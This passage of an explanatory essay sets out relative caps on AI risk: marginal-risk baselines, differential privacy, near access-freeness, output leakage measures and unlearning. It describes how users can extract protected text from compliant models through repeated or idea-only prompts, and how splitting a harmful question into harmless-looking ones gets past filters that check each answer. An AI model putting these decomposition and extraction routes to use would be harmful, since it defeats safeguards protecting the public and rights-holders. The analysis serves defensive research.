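# Capping what an AI system knows relative to a reference model

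## What a relative cap is

A relative cap allows an AI system to add at most a set amount of danger beyond what a reference already poses. The reference might be an older model, a model trained without certain documents, or a person working with a search engine. The cap does not list forbidden facts or skills. An absolute cap instead sets a limit on a test score or a probability of harm, and that limit stays the same whatever other tools exist.

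Regulators used both kinds of cap long before modern AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites two absolute caps. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. European transport regulation has a relative cap called GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. AI developers increasingly assess risk in relative terms too, usually as marginal risk, the risk a model adds over a stated baseline.

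### Some vocabulary

Most of these systems are language models, which generate text one word or word fragment at a time. To make one, a developer collects training data, a very large body of text that may include websites, books, computer code and scientific papers. A training algorithm then adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts that text well. The developer keeps the weights and uses them to run the model. Because the weights hold no index of the training documents, nobody can delete a fact from a model the way they would delete a row from a database, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

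Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive fragments in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. Two models can then be compared exactly on the same prompt and answer by dividing one model's probability for that answer by the other's.

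After this training, developers almost always fine-tune a model before releasing it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune the model too. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so a user who dislikes its refusals can train them away. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and can put filters between the model and the user.

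### The general form

Let E be a harmful outcome, such as the system printing a working recipe for a toxin, or a user actually making one. A relative cap requires, for every such outcome within its scope:

P(E with the capped system) ≤ c × P(E with the reference) + m

Here c is a factor of at least 1 and m is a margin of at least 0. An absolute cap replaces the whole right-hand side with a constant.

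The factor and the margin set very different limits depending on how often the reference produces the outcome. If the reference produces it once in a million attempts, a factor of 4 allows four in a million, while a margin of one percentage point allows about one in a hundred, roughly ten thousand times the reference's rate. If the reference produces it half the time, a factor of 2 sets no limit, while the one-point margin still limits the system to 51%. Factors therefore suit outcomes that the reference almost never produces, and margins suit outcomes that are already fairly common.

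Researchers in several fields have arrived at this inequality separately. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) bounds the probability of any output event by 2^k times its probability under a model that had no access to the protected work, so the factor is 8 when k is 3. It also gives a version with a small added margin. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) sets out a condition for unlearning with a factor e^ε and a margin δ, both borrowed from differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a set factor. The condition limits how far the altered model can rise above the reference and how far it can fall below it, while a cap needs only the upper limit. A model that refuses every question would satisfy a cap on dangerous answers but fail the two-sided condition, because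 the reference answers some questions.

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an early AI safety proposal with such a bound, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. The designer starts with a reference distribution over actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it. The system ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top 10% of the distribution, in proportion to the reference's weights. This makes any single action at most ten times as likely as under the reference, so if no action's harm is counted as negative, the expected harm is also at most ten times as high. Picking from the top 1% raises the limit to a hundred times. The bound is especially useful because it covers harms that nobody thought to list.

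It also has two weaknesses that every later version shares. It depends heavily on how the designer specifies the reference, and it weakens when the system acts repeatedly. If each of two successive actions can be up to ten times as likely as under the reference, the pair can be up to a hundred times as likely.

### Three versions and their references

Near access-freeness, the condition defined by Vyas and colleagues, is one of a family of output guarantees, which limit how likely a model is to produce particular outputs. It keeps a model's outputs within k bits of those of a reference model whose training data did not contain the protected item.

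Unlearning tries to remove the influence of a chosen part of the training data, called the forget set, from a trained model. The reference is the retrained model, which a developer trains from scratch on the rest of the data. The aim is retrain equivalence, meaning that the altered model behaves like the retrained one. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for work that has this reference, because much of the research published under that name has none. They give the example of WMDP, a widely used set of questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards, which counts lower accuracy as success without comparing it with a retrained model's score. A limit on a WMDP score is an absolute cap, even when the method used to meet it is called unlearning.

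Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance on a task that comes from access to a model, so the reference in an uplift test is the same kind of person without that access. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, includes a threshold of this type for models that significantly enable non-experts to create biological threats "as compared to other baseline resources". The reference therefore depends on which resources count as baseline, for example whether the novice has a library card or last year's chatbot.

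### Weights, outputs and use

These versions also differ in what they limit. Unlearning is meant to limit what the weights contain, output guarantees what the system produces, and uplift tests what a user achieves with it. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the others.

Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a model whose weights encode its entire training set could still meet their condition, provided it never generates the protected text. That guarantee may be enough for a closed model, but it offers much less for an open-weight model because it covers only the original generation procedure, which a user can change.

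A model can also output information that is absent from its training data. Bogen and colleagues describe a developer who removes every record of a certain phone number and retrains the model from scratch. The new model may still generate the number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. In their second case, a developer retrains a model without one individual's records, but the training data still cover many similar people. When a user enters that individual's demographics and address, the model combines these with what it learned from the others to reveal sensitive information about the individual's health.

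The connection between outputs and use is even looser. Innocuous answers can serve a harmful plan, and Bogen and colleagues argue that controlling this would require anticipating how people behave in an unbounded number of contexts. Dangerous answers can also lead to no harm. The Frontier Model Forum notes that information alone may not be enough to make a biological weapon, which also has practical requirements such as a wet laboratory and dangerous materials. A cap on outputs can therefore be too lax or too strict as a way to limit harm, and one cannot tell which by studying the outputs.

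### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, novices complete a harmful task 2% of the time without AI, 10% with a model already on the market, and 12% with a new model awaiting release. For now, we treat these figures as exact.

| Rule | Highest success rate it permits | New model, at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ceiling of 5% | 5% | Fails |
| Tolerance of 5 points over the existing model | 15% | Passes |
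| Tolerance of 5 points over no AI | 7% | Fails |

In this example, everyone agrees on the measurements and the size of the tolerance, so the verdict depends only on the choice of reference. The same is true if the tolerance is expressed as a factor. The new model has 1.2 times the success rate of the existing model and 6 times the rate without AI, so a rule that allows a doubling would pass it when the reference is the existing model and fail it when the reference is no AI.

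*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names the two references. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. The post-AI comparison estimates what this release will change while the existing model stays on the market. The pre-AI comparison estimates how much AI as a whole has changed the danger, and the existing model would have failed it too, at 8 points over.

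Even the narrower question is harder than it looks in the table, because the 10% figure assumes that everyone who would misuse the new model would otherwise use the existing one. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, doubt assumptions like this because bad actors may not know that a capable model is already available, or may find it awkward to use. If half of them would otherwise work without AI, the true reference is 6%, the midpoint of 2% and 10%. The new model then adds 6 points and fails the rule it passed when the reference was 10%.

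In the last row of the table, a tolerance of 5 points over a fixed and known 2% is a ceiling of 7%. A relative cap is therefore equivalent to an absolute cap when its reference is frozen and fully measured. The two differ only when the reference changes or its level of risk is unknown.

### Why developers compare

The main attraction of a relative cap is that it can be used when nobody knows the absolute level of risk, which is often the case. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear engineering, where analysts can often calculate probabilities from the historical failure rates of components. Estimates of AI risk are mostly qualitative, and where numbers exist they often come from consulting experts. Williams and colleagues explain that catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little evidence to learn from,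 but that a comparison can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system but have no record of correct answers against which to grade either one, because outcomes arrive late, cost too much to establish or can never be known. It proposes assessing the difference between the two.

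A relative cap is also attractive because much dangerous knowledge is already public. The Frontier Model Forum reserves its members' strictest procedures for models that increase risk, and excludes those that only match existing tools such as search engines. Vyas and colleagues describe a limiting case in which a user pastes a protected text into the prompt and tells the model to print it. The reference model will print it, so the capped model is allowed to as well. Under an absolute ban, this would be a violation even though the user has gained nothing.

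A relative cap also leaves the rule-writer with fewer decisions about what the model may know. Yoon and colleagues observe that an order to forget bomb-making leaves unclear whether the model should lose only step-by-step instructions or broadly relevant chemistry as well. Under a relative cap, the model may keep whatever chemistry the reference model has. But somebody still has to choose which documents to leave out of the reference model's training data, so some of these decisions are made at that earlier stage.

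Researchers can measure a difference in performance on a test task, but to convert it into a difference in harm they need an absolute quantity, the number of people who will try. In the example, a rise from 10% to 12% means one more expected success if 50 people attempt the task, and 100 more if 5,000 do. Anyone who sets the tolerance at 5 points is therefore making a judgement, stated or not, about how many people will try.

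### The basic limit

If the reference model is dangerous, a cap set relative to it permits a dangerous new model. If the existing model in the example had a success rate of 60%, the 5-point tolerance would allow 65%, even with no error in the reasoning. GAMAB works tolerably for railways because existing trains are acceptably safe. The comparison is no longer persuasive when the existing system is not acceptably safe. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more fatalities.

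One critic of the industry puts this more bluntly in a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *marginal risk is bs*, objecting that the concept, once institutions adopt it, "justifies unacceptable risk-taking". Another contributor replies that marginal risk would still be a fair guide to total risk, because with only three to ten leading developers, each should add no less than a third to a tenth of the total. A counterexample, close to one raised in the same thread, is three developers that each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is 96% with two of them and 99.2% with all three. Measured against a world that already contains the other two, each developer adds only 3.2 percentage points, so all three pass a 5-point tolerance.

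## Guarantees modelled on differential privacy

### A standard that no useful database can meet

A statistical database, such as a census or a collection of hospital records, is meant to help analysts learn about a population. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a strict privacy standard under which access to such a database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. As a relative cap, this standard uses an analyst who has never seen the database as the reference and allows no extra knowledge about any individual.

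In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Cynthia Dwork proved that no useful database can meet this standard, because an adversary may also have information from outside the database. In Dwork's example, a person's exact height is a sensitive secret, and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. Suppose an adversary knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact alone reveals little about her height, but the adversary can combine it with the published Lithuanian average to work out her exact height. This is true whether or not Gross's own record is in the database.

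The general proof shows how to construct outside information that works for any useful release. A release is useful only if analysts learn something from it that they could not have predicted. An accomplice who knows the data can turn those unpredictable facts into a string of random-looking bits, r, and use r as a key to encrypt a secret about somebody. The encrypted secret is the outside information. An adversary who also has the release can recompute r and almost always recover the secret, but has almost no chance of doing so without the release.

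Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, concede that this adversary is "arguably contrived". They add that the attack needs little computation as long as the secret is easy to find in the data, so limiting the adversary's computing power would not prevent it. They see the obstacle as the requirement that the database be useful, because a database that publishes nothing, or only noise, is perfectly private. The result still stands, and *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) restates it informally: any mechanism that releases non-trivial information about a database violates Dalenius's condition for some outside information.

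Encryption can keep a message from an eavesdropper because only the intended recipient holds the key. Dwork points out that the legitimate user of a database is also the adversary. A company that offers a language model to the public without vetting its users is in a similar position, because it can't give a chemistry student a key that a poisoner would lack.

### Differential privacy

The height example works even if Gross never gave her data to anyone, so deleting her record would not protect her. Dwork therefore changed the reference from an analyst with no database to an analyst with the same database minus one record. She described this as a move from absolute to relative guarantees.

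Let K be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and publishes something about it. K gives ε-differential privacy if, for all datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one record, and for every set S of possible results,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

The designer chooses ε, and smaller values give stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. If an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover Gross, a refusal is at most 1.105 times as likely with her record in the data as without it. The inequality also holds with D₁ and D₂ swapped, so her record cannot make any result much less likely either. A later version adds a small margin δ to the right-hand side, which corresponds to m in the general form of a relative cap.

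To achieve this, Dwork adds random noise to each answer, scaled to the most that one record could change it. One person can change a count by at most 1, so at ε = 0.1 the procedure adds noise with an average size of 10. That is negligible in a count of 50,000 patients but twice the size of a count of five. Analysts can still learn about the population while the noise hides any one person's contribution.

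Differential privacy does not prevent some disclosures. The adversary in the height example still learns Gross's height, to within the noise. Differential privacy guarantees only that her own record contributed almost nothing to that. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) describes this as restricting the guarantee to information directly included in the data.

### From one record to a field of knowledge

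Training a language model is also a randomised procedure applied to a dataset, so a developer can train a model with differential privacy, treating each document as a record. The model would then behave almost as if any given document had been absent. This is useful if the secret is in one document, such as a patient's letter. But knowledge of how to make a toxin is usually spread over many documents, and the guarantee weakens with each one. If c records change together, the permitted factor rises from e^ε to e^(εc).

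| Documents removed, at ε = 0.1 each | Factor by which a probability may change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 22,000 |
| 10,000 | e^1000, or about 10^434 |

No probability can exceed 1, so a permitted increase by a factor of 10^434 places no limit on anything the reference model has a realistic chance of producing. The guarantee therefore no longer rules out that the model has learned the field, although the model may not have learned it, since the factor is a worst case.

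The developer could choose a much smaller ε. Limiting the combined effect of 10,000 documents on the probability of any output to a factor of e, or about 2.7, would require an ε of 0.0001. But differential privacy treats all records alike, so the same limit would apply to every other set of 10,000 documents, including those on bridge design or Portuguese grammar. A model trained this way could learn very little that is specific to any subject covered by only that many documents.

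This behaviour is intentional. Dwork's purpose was to reveal aggregate information about large groups, and she writes that "we should expect privacy bounds to disintegrate with increasing group size". A field of knowledge is also aggregate information, since it is recorded across many documents rather than being specific to one. A cap on it needs a definition that applies only to the protected part of the training data.

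### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues found such a definition in copyright law. In the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the protected work and that the defendant's work is substantially similar to it. Two poets who independently write the same poem have not infringed each other's copyright. A model trained without a work is therefore the natural reference for a model trained on it.

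Vyas and colleagues start their definition with a function called safe, which assigns to each protected work C a model trained without access to C. The designer chooses the function. The obvious choice is to retrain the model without C, but that takes a separate model for every protected work. They also suggest using a model trained on a small, vetted dataset, or one trained only on data from before C existed.

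The designer must also decide how much material counts as one work. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, ask whether the unit should be a chapter of a Harry Potter book, the whole book or the whole series. For copyright, Vyas and colleagues prefer small units, such as one painting rather than an artist's collected works, because the law protects particular expressions and not a style. The mathematics does not require small units. A designer who wanted to cap dangerous knowledge could let C stand for every document in a field, and the reference would then be a model that had seen none of them. The factor would then not grow with the number of documents, provided that somebody could identify them all.

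A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every protected work C and every output y that p can produce,

log₂ [ p(y|x) / safe_C(y|x) ] ≤ k

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the model outputs y given prompt x. The number k is the divergence budget in bits, so each extra bit doubles the permitted ratio.

A bound on whole classes of outputs follows in two steps. The condition can be rewritten as p(y|x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y|x) for each single output. Let E be any set of outputs, such as all texts substantially similar to C. Adding up the inequality over every y in E gives

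p(E|x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(E|x)

The proof does not depend on what E contains, so the bound holds for any definition of similarity a court might later adopt.

Vyas and colleagues also give a weaker version in which only the average of the logarithm must stay within k bits. This allows occasional outputs for which the logarithm is far above k, so a comparable bound on events requires the further assumption that the logarithm rarely strays from its average. The bound also includes an added margin for the cases where it does.

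### The construction from two shards

Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical with millions of works, so Vyas and colleagues use only two. They split the training data into two parts, or shards, so that each protected work appears in only one of them, and train models q₁ and q₂ on one shard each. For any given work, at least one of the two models was trained without it and can serve as its reference.

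The combined model gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities, and then scales all the results up so that they sum to 1:

p(y|x) = min{q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x)} / Z(x)

Z(x), the sum of the smaller probabilities, measures how much the two models overlap on prompt x. It equals 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they have no output in common. Since the smaller probability cannot exceed either q₁ or q₂, p is at most 1/Z(x) times each, and the budget for that prompt is log₂(1/Z(x)) bits.

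In an example from the paper, two models have each memorised one work from their own shard and output it half the time. Otherwise, both sample from the same ordinary distribution, which contains neither work. The minimum of the two models' probabilities is zero for each memorised work, because one of the models never produces it. For every other output, the minimum is half its probability under the ordinary distribution, so Z is 1/2 and the budget is 1 bit. After rescaling, the combined model samples only from the ordinary distribution and never outputs either work.

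If a work appears in up to m items of the training data, the construction needs m + 1 shards to guarantee that at least one doesn't contain it. The developer can instead group related items and keep each group in a single shard. Vyas and colleagues recommend clustering by content or by author, and expect the results to be approximate. They also describe a version that starts from any existing model and rejects outputs above a threshold. This is one of several decoding methods that enforce a divergence budget.

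### Differences from differential privacy

The two definitions look alike, with k in place of ε, but Vyas and colleagues carefully distinguish them. A model violates privacy if it leaks a person's diagnosis in any wording, but it may freely use the ideas in a protected work because copyright concerns how those ideas are worded. A leak of a few bits can be serious for privacy but is rarely enough to infringe a copyright.

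Differential privacy limits how much the trained model can depend on a record, while near access-freeness limits only the model's outputs and, as the previous section noted, allows the weights to contain the whole training set. Differentially private training usually requires extra randomness, but the shard construction adds none and works with any training algorithm. Near access-freeness also compares the model with a reference model that the designer picks, whereas differential privacy always compares a procedure with itself, run on slightly different data.

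Finally, near access-freeness sets only an upper limit, which is much easier to satisfy than a two-sided condition, as an example in the paper's appendix shows. Suppose a model that has seen an image reproduces it once in 1,000 attempts, and a reference model that has not seen it does so once in a million. The combined model reproduces it at almost exactly the reference's rate. A two-sided condition would also forbid the combined model's rate from falling far below that of the model that saw the image. No model can be close to both rates, since they differ by a factor of 1,000. Even the best compromise would differ from each by a factor of about 32.

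Differential privacy is a stricter condition than near access-freeness. Chen and colleagues note that a model trained with differential privacy is automatically near access-free, apart from a change of units, when the reference model is trained by the same procedure without the work. They also note that the guarantees in the original experiments ranged from about 10 to 1,000 bits. With guarantees that loose, they considered it unclear whether the new methods had any advantage over private training. After running their own experiments, they concluded that using private training for this purpose greatly reduces performance.

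### Long texts and short facts

The event bound is stronger when the event is less likely under the reference model. If the reference model has a 2^-40 chance, about one in a trillion, of producing a particular paragraph by accident, a budget of 10 bits limits the capped model to at most 1,024 times that chance, which is 2^-30, or about one in a billion. If the reference model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, a budget of only 3 bits allows the capped model up to 8 times that chance, or 40%.

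Such bounds therefore protect long texts much better than short facts. This is an inference from the arithmetic. Vyas and colleagues don't claim it, though their remarks on privacy suggest the same conclusion. A model that has never seen a particular page of prose has almost no chance of reproducing it, and the chance shrinks exponentially as the page gets longer. But a model can guess a short fact, which may be a single number or a choice between a few known options. If there are 20 options and the reference model guesses at random, a bound of 4.3 bits allows the capped model to answer correctly every time.

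In the larger language model that Vyas and colleagues tested, the average budget was about 0.23 bits per fragment of text, while each fragment carried about 3.2 bits of unpredictability. Over 100 fragments, the budget is 23 bits and the unpredictability about 320 bits, so with these averages the chance of reproducing a given passage stays below about 2^-297. They call this a crude interpretation, and its assumptions will not strictly hold. In an experiment with small images, the budget was about 501 bits, well below the roughly 7,680 bits they estimate a single image carries. A budget of 501 bits would place no limit on a fact, which takes far fewer bits to state.

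A smaller budget would limit facts more tightly but would severely restrict long answers. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on medical abstracts and found that the divergence between a combined model and its two components grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text. A budget of 3 bits for a whole answer might suit a one-word reply, but it would force a long, harmless essay to stay very close to what the reference would have written. A budget of 10 bits leaves somewhat more room for the essay, but it also allows the system to give nearly every time a fact that the reference gets right once in 1,000 attempts.

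### Checking the budget and choosing the reference

To verify the condition for a given prompt, an auditor would have to compare the two models on every possible output, and the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. Chen and colleagues propose estimating the average divergence from random samples, and calculate that 100 to 1,000 samples are enough for a sentence of 20 fragments. But the simple form of the event bound requires the maximum divergence. An output that the model gives once in a million attempts will probably not appear among 1,000 samples, even if it is far over budget.

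They also object that the designer's freedom to choose the safe model makes the measure unreliable. A defendant could choose a different safe model for each prompt and each work. A company with more resources could train better safe models and report a smaller k without changing the product. For a safety cap, the remedy would be to have someone other than the developer choose the reference model, and to fix that choice before anyone measures the divergence.

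The reference model must also be free of the protected material, which is hard to ensure when texts quote, summarise and imitate one another. If a work's wording appears in reviews and fan fiction in the training data, the reference model has in effect had access to the work. The bound still holds, but it compares the product with a reference model that may itself copy.

### How a compliant model can still copy

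Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that models can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying. The proofs rely on two gaps in the definition. It does not cover prompts that depend on the training data, and its guarantee does not hold across many prompts.

The first gap is that the shard construction's budget varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose that one of the two models has seen a fact and always states it when asked, while the other has not seen it and guesses it 5% of the time. The smaller of the two probabilities is 5% for the correct answer and zero for everything else, since the first model never gives another answer. Rescaling turns the 5% into 100%, so the combined model gives the correct answer every time. The theorem still holds, because the overlap Z is 0.05 and the budget for this prompt is therefore 4.3 bits, which is exactly enough to raise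 5% to 100%.

Cohen's theorem, based on an observation by Thomas Steinke, shows that the same thing can happen with entire works. The underlying models in the proof contain a lookup table that matches a description of each work's ideas to its full text. A user who enters only the ideas, which copyright does not protect, gets the full text with probability 1, as long as no other work in the data has the same ideas. Cohen imagines a user who asks for rhyming advice on fear, loneliness and making one's way in life, and receives Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* word for word.

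When a cap is built from two shards, the two models disagree most on subjects that only one shard covers, so the budget is largest where a safety cap needs it to be small. A designer can prevent this by fixing one k for all prompts, but then the construction may have no solution for some of them. If q₁ and q₂ have no output in common on a prompt, no model can be within a finite distance of both.

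The second theorem applies even when k is fixed and small. The proof uses a reference model that ignores the prompt and outputs random bits, so it reveals nothing about the training data. With a budget of 10 bits, the capped model may answer each of a series of prompts with the next 10 bits of its training data. The reference produces any given 10-bit string with probability 1/1,024, so every answer is within budget. After 100 prompts, the user has a text of 1,000 bits. A budget below one bit slows this extraction but does not prevent it. At 0.1 bits, the model can return the correct value of a bit 53.6% of the time, and a user can repeat each question until the majority is clear.

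Nobody would train such models by accident, and Cohen allows that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings. But the proofs show that the definition is not sufficient on its own. Cohen also discusses an experiment on image models by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, in which repeated requests using a picture's original caption raised the chance of an infringing copy from 0.40% to 13.64%. He considers this strong evidence of weakness, but notes that the protection they tested differs from the published algorithm.

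The second failure occurs because the guarantee covers one output at a time, so the total budget over n prompts can reach n × k bits. Chen and colleagues explain that private training avoids this problem because its limit applies to the trained model and covers any number of outputs. The guarantee still holds if the developer gives the model away.

### Clean-room protection

Cohen's replacement takes its name from clean-room design in engineering. A company that wants to build a compatible product gives a team the specifications of the original but no access to the original. Even if the result resembles the original, the team cannot have copied it.

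The definition compares what a person finally produces in two situations. In the real situation, the person can prompt a model trained on the full dataset as often as they like and draw on whatever else they know. In the imaginary clean room, the same person uses a model trained on the dataset without a work c or anything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, in the clean room, their probability of producing something substantially similar to c, or to any other protected work that the dataset gives no access to, is at most β. This must hold for every protected work c and whatever the user already knows. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if, in the real situation, every β-blameless user's probability of copying any protected work is at most κ.

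The comparison covers the whole interaction, so a user gains nothing by spreading a request over many prompts. Under mild assumptions, the definition also rules out what Cohen calls tainted training methods. With such a method, a user who knows only a work's ideas can recover protected text from any dataset.

Differential privacy implies clean-room protection when the dataset is golden, meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given protected work. Removing a work and its derivatives then removes at most one record, which is the change that differential privacy covers. Whatever the user does with the model, any outcome is at most e^ε times as likely as in the clean room, plus δ. Adding up over all N protected works in the dataset gives

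κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

The factor N makes this a weak guarantee for large datasets. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, the formula multiplies β by about 30 million. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β of about one in a million or one in a billion. A β of one in a billion limits the chance of copying something to about 3%, but the formula gives no guarantee if β is one in a million. A famous novelist who will accept only a one-in-a-billion risk would need a β of about 3 × 10^-17. (Cohen's text has 10^-15, which does not follow from the formula.) Cohen considers the factor N pessimistic, since most works don't resemble what a given user is writing, and describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest.

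The other conditions are also hard to meet. Cohen thinks that a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items, which might be enough for fine-tuning, is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to train a general model from scratch is "hopeless". No one, including the user, can check whether the user is blameless.

For capping dangerous knowledge, the proof's comparison between the real situation and the clean room is more useful than its final result, because the comparison holds for every user, blameless or not. Someone trying to make a toxin would succeed with probability at most e^ε times their probability with a model trained without the removed document, plus δ. This bounds uplift using only the training method, without a trial on people. But a field of knowledge cannot satisfy the golden condition, because the same facts appear in many documents. If the clean room has to exclude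 10,000 of them, the factor is again e^(10,000 × ε).

### Measuring leakage against what the asker believes

The references so far have been models or datasets. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the asker's own beliefs as the reference. It addresses people who split a harmful question into harmless-looking ones and combine the answers. A filter that inspects each answer separately may find nothing to block.

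Their measure, impermissible information leakage, applies to a question whose correct answer the asker should not learn. Let p₀ be the probability that the asker gives to the correct answer before using the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. Then

leakage = p₁ × log₂(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm measures how much the asker's confidence has grown. Glukhov and colleagues multiply it by p₁ because a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is much less dangerous than a rise from 10% to 90%, although both are ninefold.

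| Asker | Belief before | Belief after | Leakage in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 90% | 3.75 |
| Someone with a vague idea | 10% | 90% | 2.85 |
| Expert | 80% | 90% | 0.15 |
| Someone who stays ignorant | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.03 |

The same model can therefore leak a great deal to a novice and almost nothing to an expert. An asker who already knows the answer gains nothing, just as a user who pastes a protected text into the prompt gains nothing under near access-freeness. But p₀ describes only what the asker believes, so a model that repeats a library textbook to a novice counts as leaking, even though the novice could have looked it up. This makes the reference stricter than one that includes a library or a search engine.

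Glukhov and colleagues average the leakage over the model's possible answers to turn the measure into a guarantee. They count only movement towards impermissible conclusions, so convincing a would-be attacker of something harmless does not count as leakage. The provider cannot observe anyone's beliefs, so it must assume a range of possible starting beliefs and limit the worst-case leakage across those beliefs and all possible questions.

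Leakage also adds up over repeated questions. If a safeguard limits each answer to b bits, then over n questions

total leakage ≤ n × b + a dependence term

With 50 questions at 0.1 bits each, the first part comes to 5 bits, enough to raise an asker's chance of being right from 1 in 32 to certainty. The second part measures how much the answers depend on one another, given what the asker wants to know. It is zero if the answers are conditionally independent.

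The dependence term can be the larger of the two, and Dwork's proof gives an example. Suppose one answer contains an encrypted secret and another contains the key. Each is random noise on its own, so b is zero, and the dependence term accounts for the whole secret that they leak together. A provider that checks answers one at a time would record no leakage. The bound is designed for a safeguard that cannot consider earlier conversations, which is realistic when a user can start new chats or open new accounts.

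Glukhov and colleagues construct one safeguard that meets such a limit. It gives the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply. The provider sets t to the permitted leakage divided by the worst-case leakage. If the worst case is 2 bits and the limit is 0.1, users receive a real answer 5% of the time. To keep the total at 0.1 bits over 20 questions, the provider would have to cut the rate to one real answer in 400, even if the answers are independent. The model's usefulness to honest users falls in the same proportion wherever the provider applies the safeguard.

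A cleverer safeguard could let honest users learn more, but Glukhov and colleagues prove an upper limit on what they can learn under any safeguard of this kind. The limit is higher when the honest question has little to do with the forbidden one, or when the answers mainly lead would-be attackers towards permissible conclusions. A historian would lose little under a well-designed safeguard, but a vaccine researcher could lose most of the model's usefulness, because their questions overlap with those of someone building a biological weapon.

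## Matching a model that never saw the data: definitions and limits

Guarantees about a model's outputs offer little protection once anyone can download the model. Unlearning instead changes the weights. The usual goal is to match the retrained model, which is trained only on the retain set (all the training data except the forget set).

### Why a retrained model

Demand for unlearning came largely from privacy law. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, point to Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people request the erasure of their personal data, for example after they withdraw consent. If a developer has already trained a model on the data, deleting the stored copy leaves the data's influence in the weights. Retraining without the data removes all of that influence.

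The retrained model still answers some questions about the forget set correctly, because it generalises from similar material, so simply counting wrong answers would not be a good test of unlearning. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) separate memorisation from generalisation with a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model gets an example right after training on the full dataset, minus the probability after training on everything except that example. If somebody has labelled a photograph of a cat as a chair, a model will reproduce that label only if it trained on that photograph, so the score is high. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, the score is close to zero. Retraining removes only the knowledge that depends on having seen the forget set, so a model that fails on every example in it has usually lost more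 than retraining would remove.

Many popular methods overshoot because they train the model to do badly on the forget set, whereas a retrained model is just trained without it. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derived the resulting gap for linear regression and showed that it disappears only when the method puts no weight on raising the error. They also tuned several methods on images of handwritten digits until the average error on the forget set matched the retrained model's. The methods' outputs could still differ substantially from the retrained model's and from one another.

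The drawback of retraining is the amount of computation it takes. The SISA method reduces this by splitting the data into shards and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a review, describes such schemes as impractical for a model that a developer has already trained in the ordinary way. It also describes even partial retraining as prohibitively expensive for models with billions of parameters.

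When retraining is not feasible, Yoon and colleagues ask researchers to name a substitute and state what it approximates. The substitute could be a smaller retrained model, or a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the forget set entered training. This choice changes the limit a safety cap sets. A smaller model will probably know less than a full-sized retrained one, which makes the cap stricter. An early checkpoint also lacks everything harmless that the model learned later.

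### What the definitions require

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) measures retrain equivalence on a set of test inputs. The squared distance between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions, averaged over those inputs, must not exceed a chosen tolerance.

That compares two particular models, but training is random. The starting weights and the order of the data vary, so retraining twice produces two somewhat different models. A stricter definition therefore compares probabilities. A method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset, every forget set and every set R of possible models,

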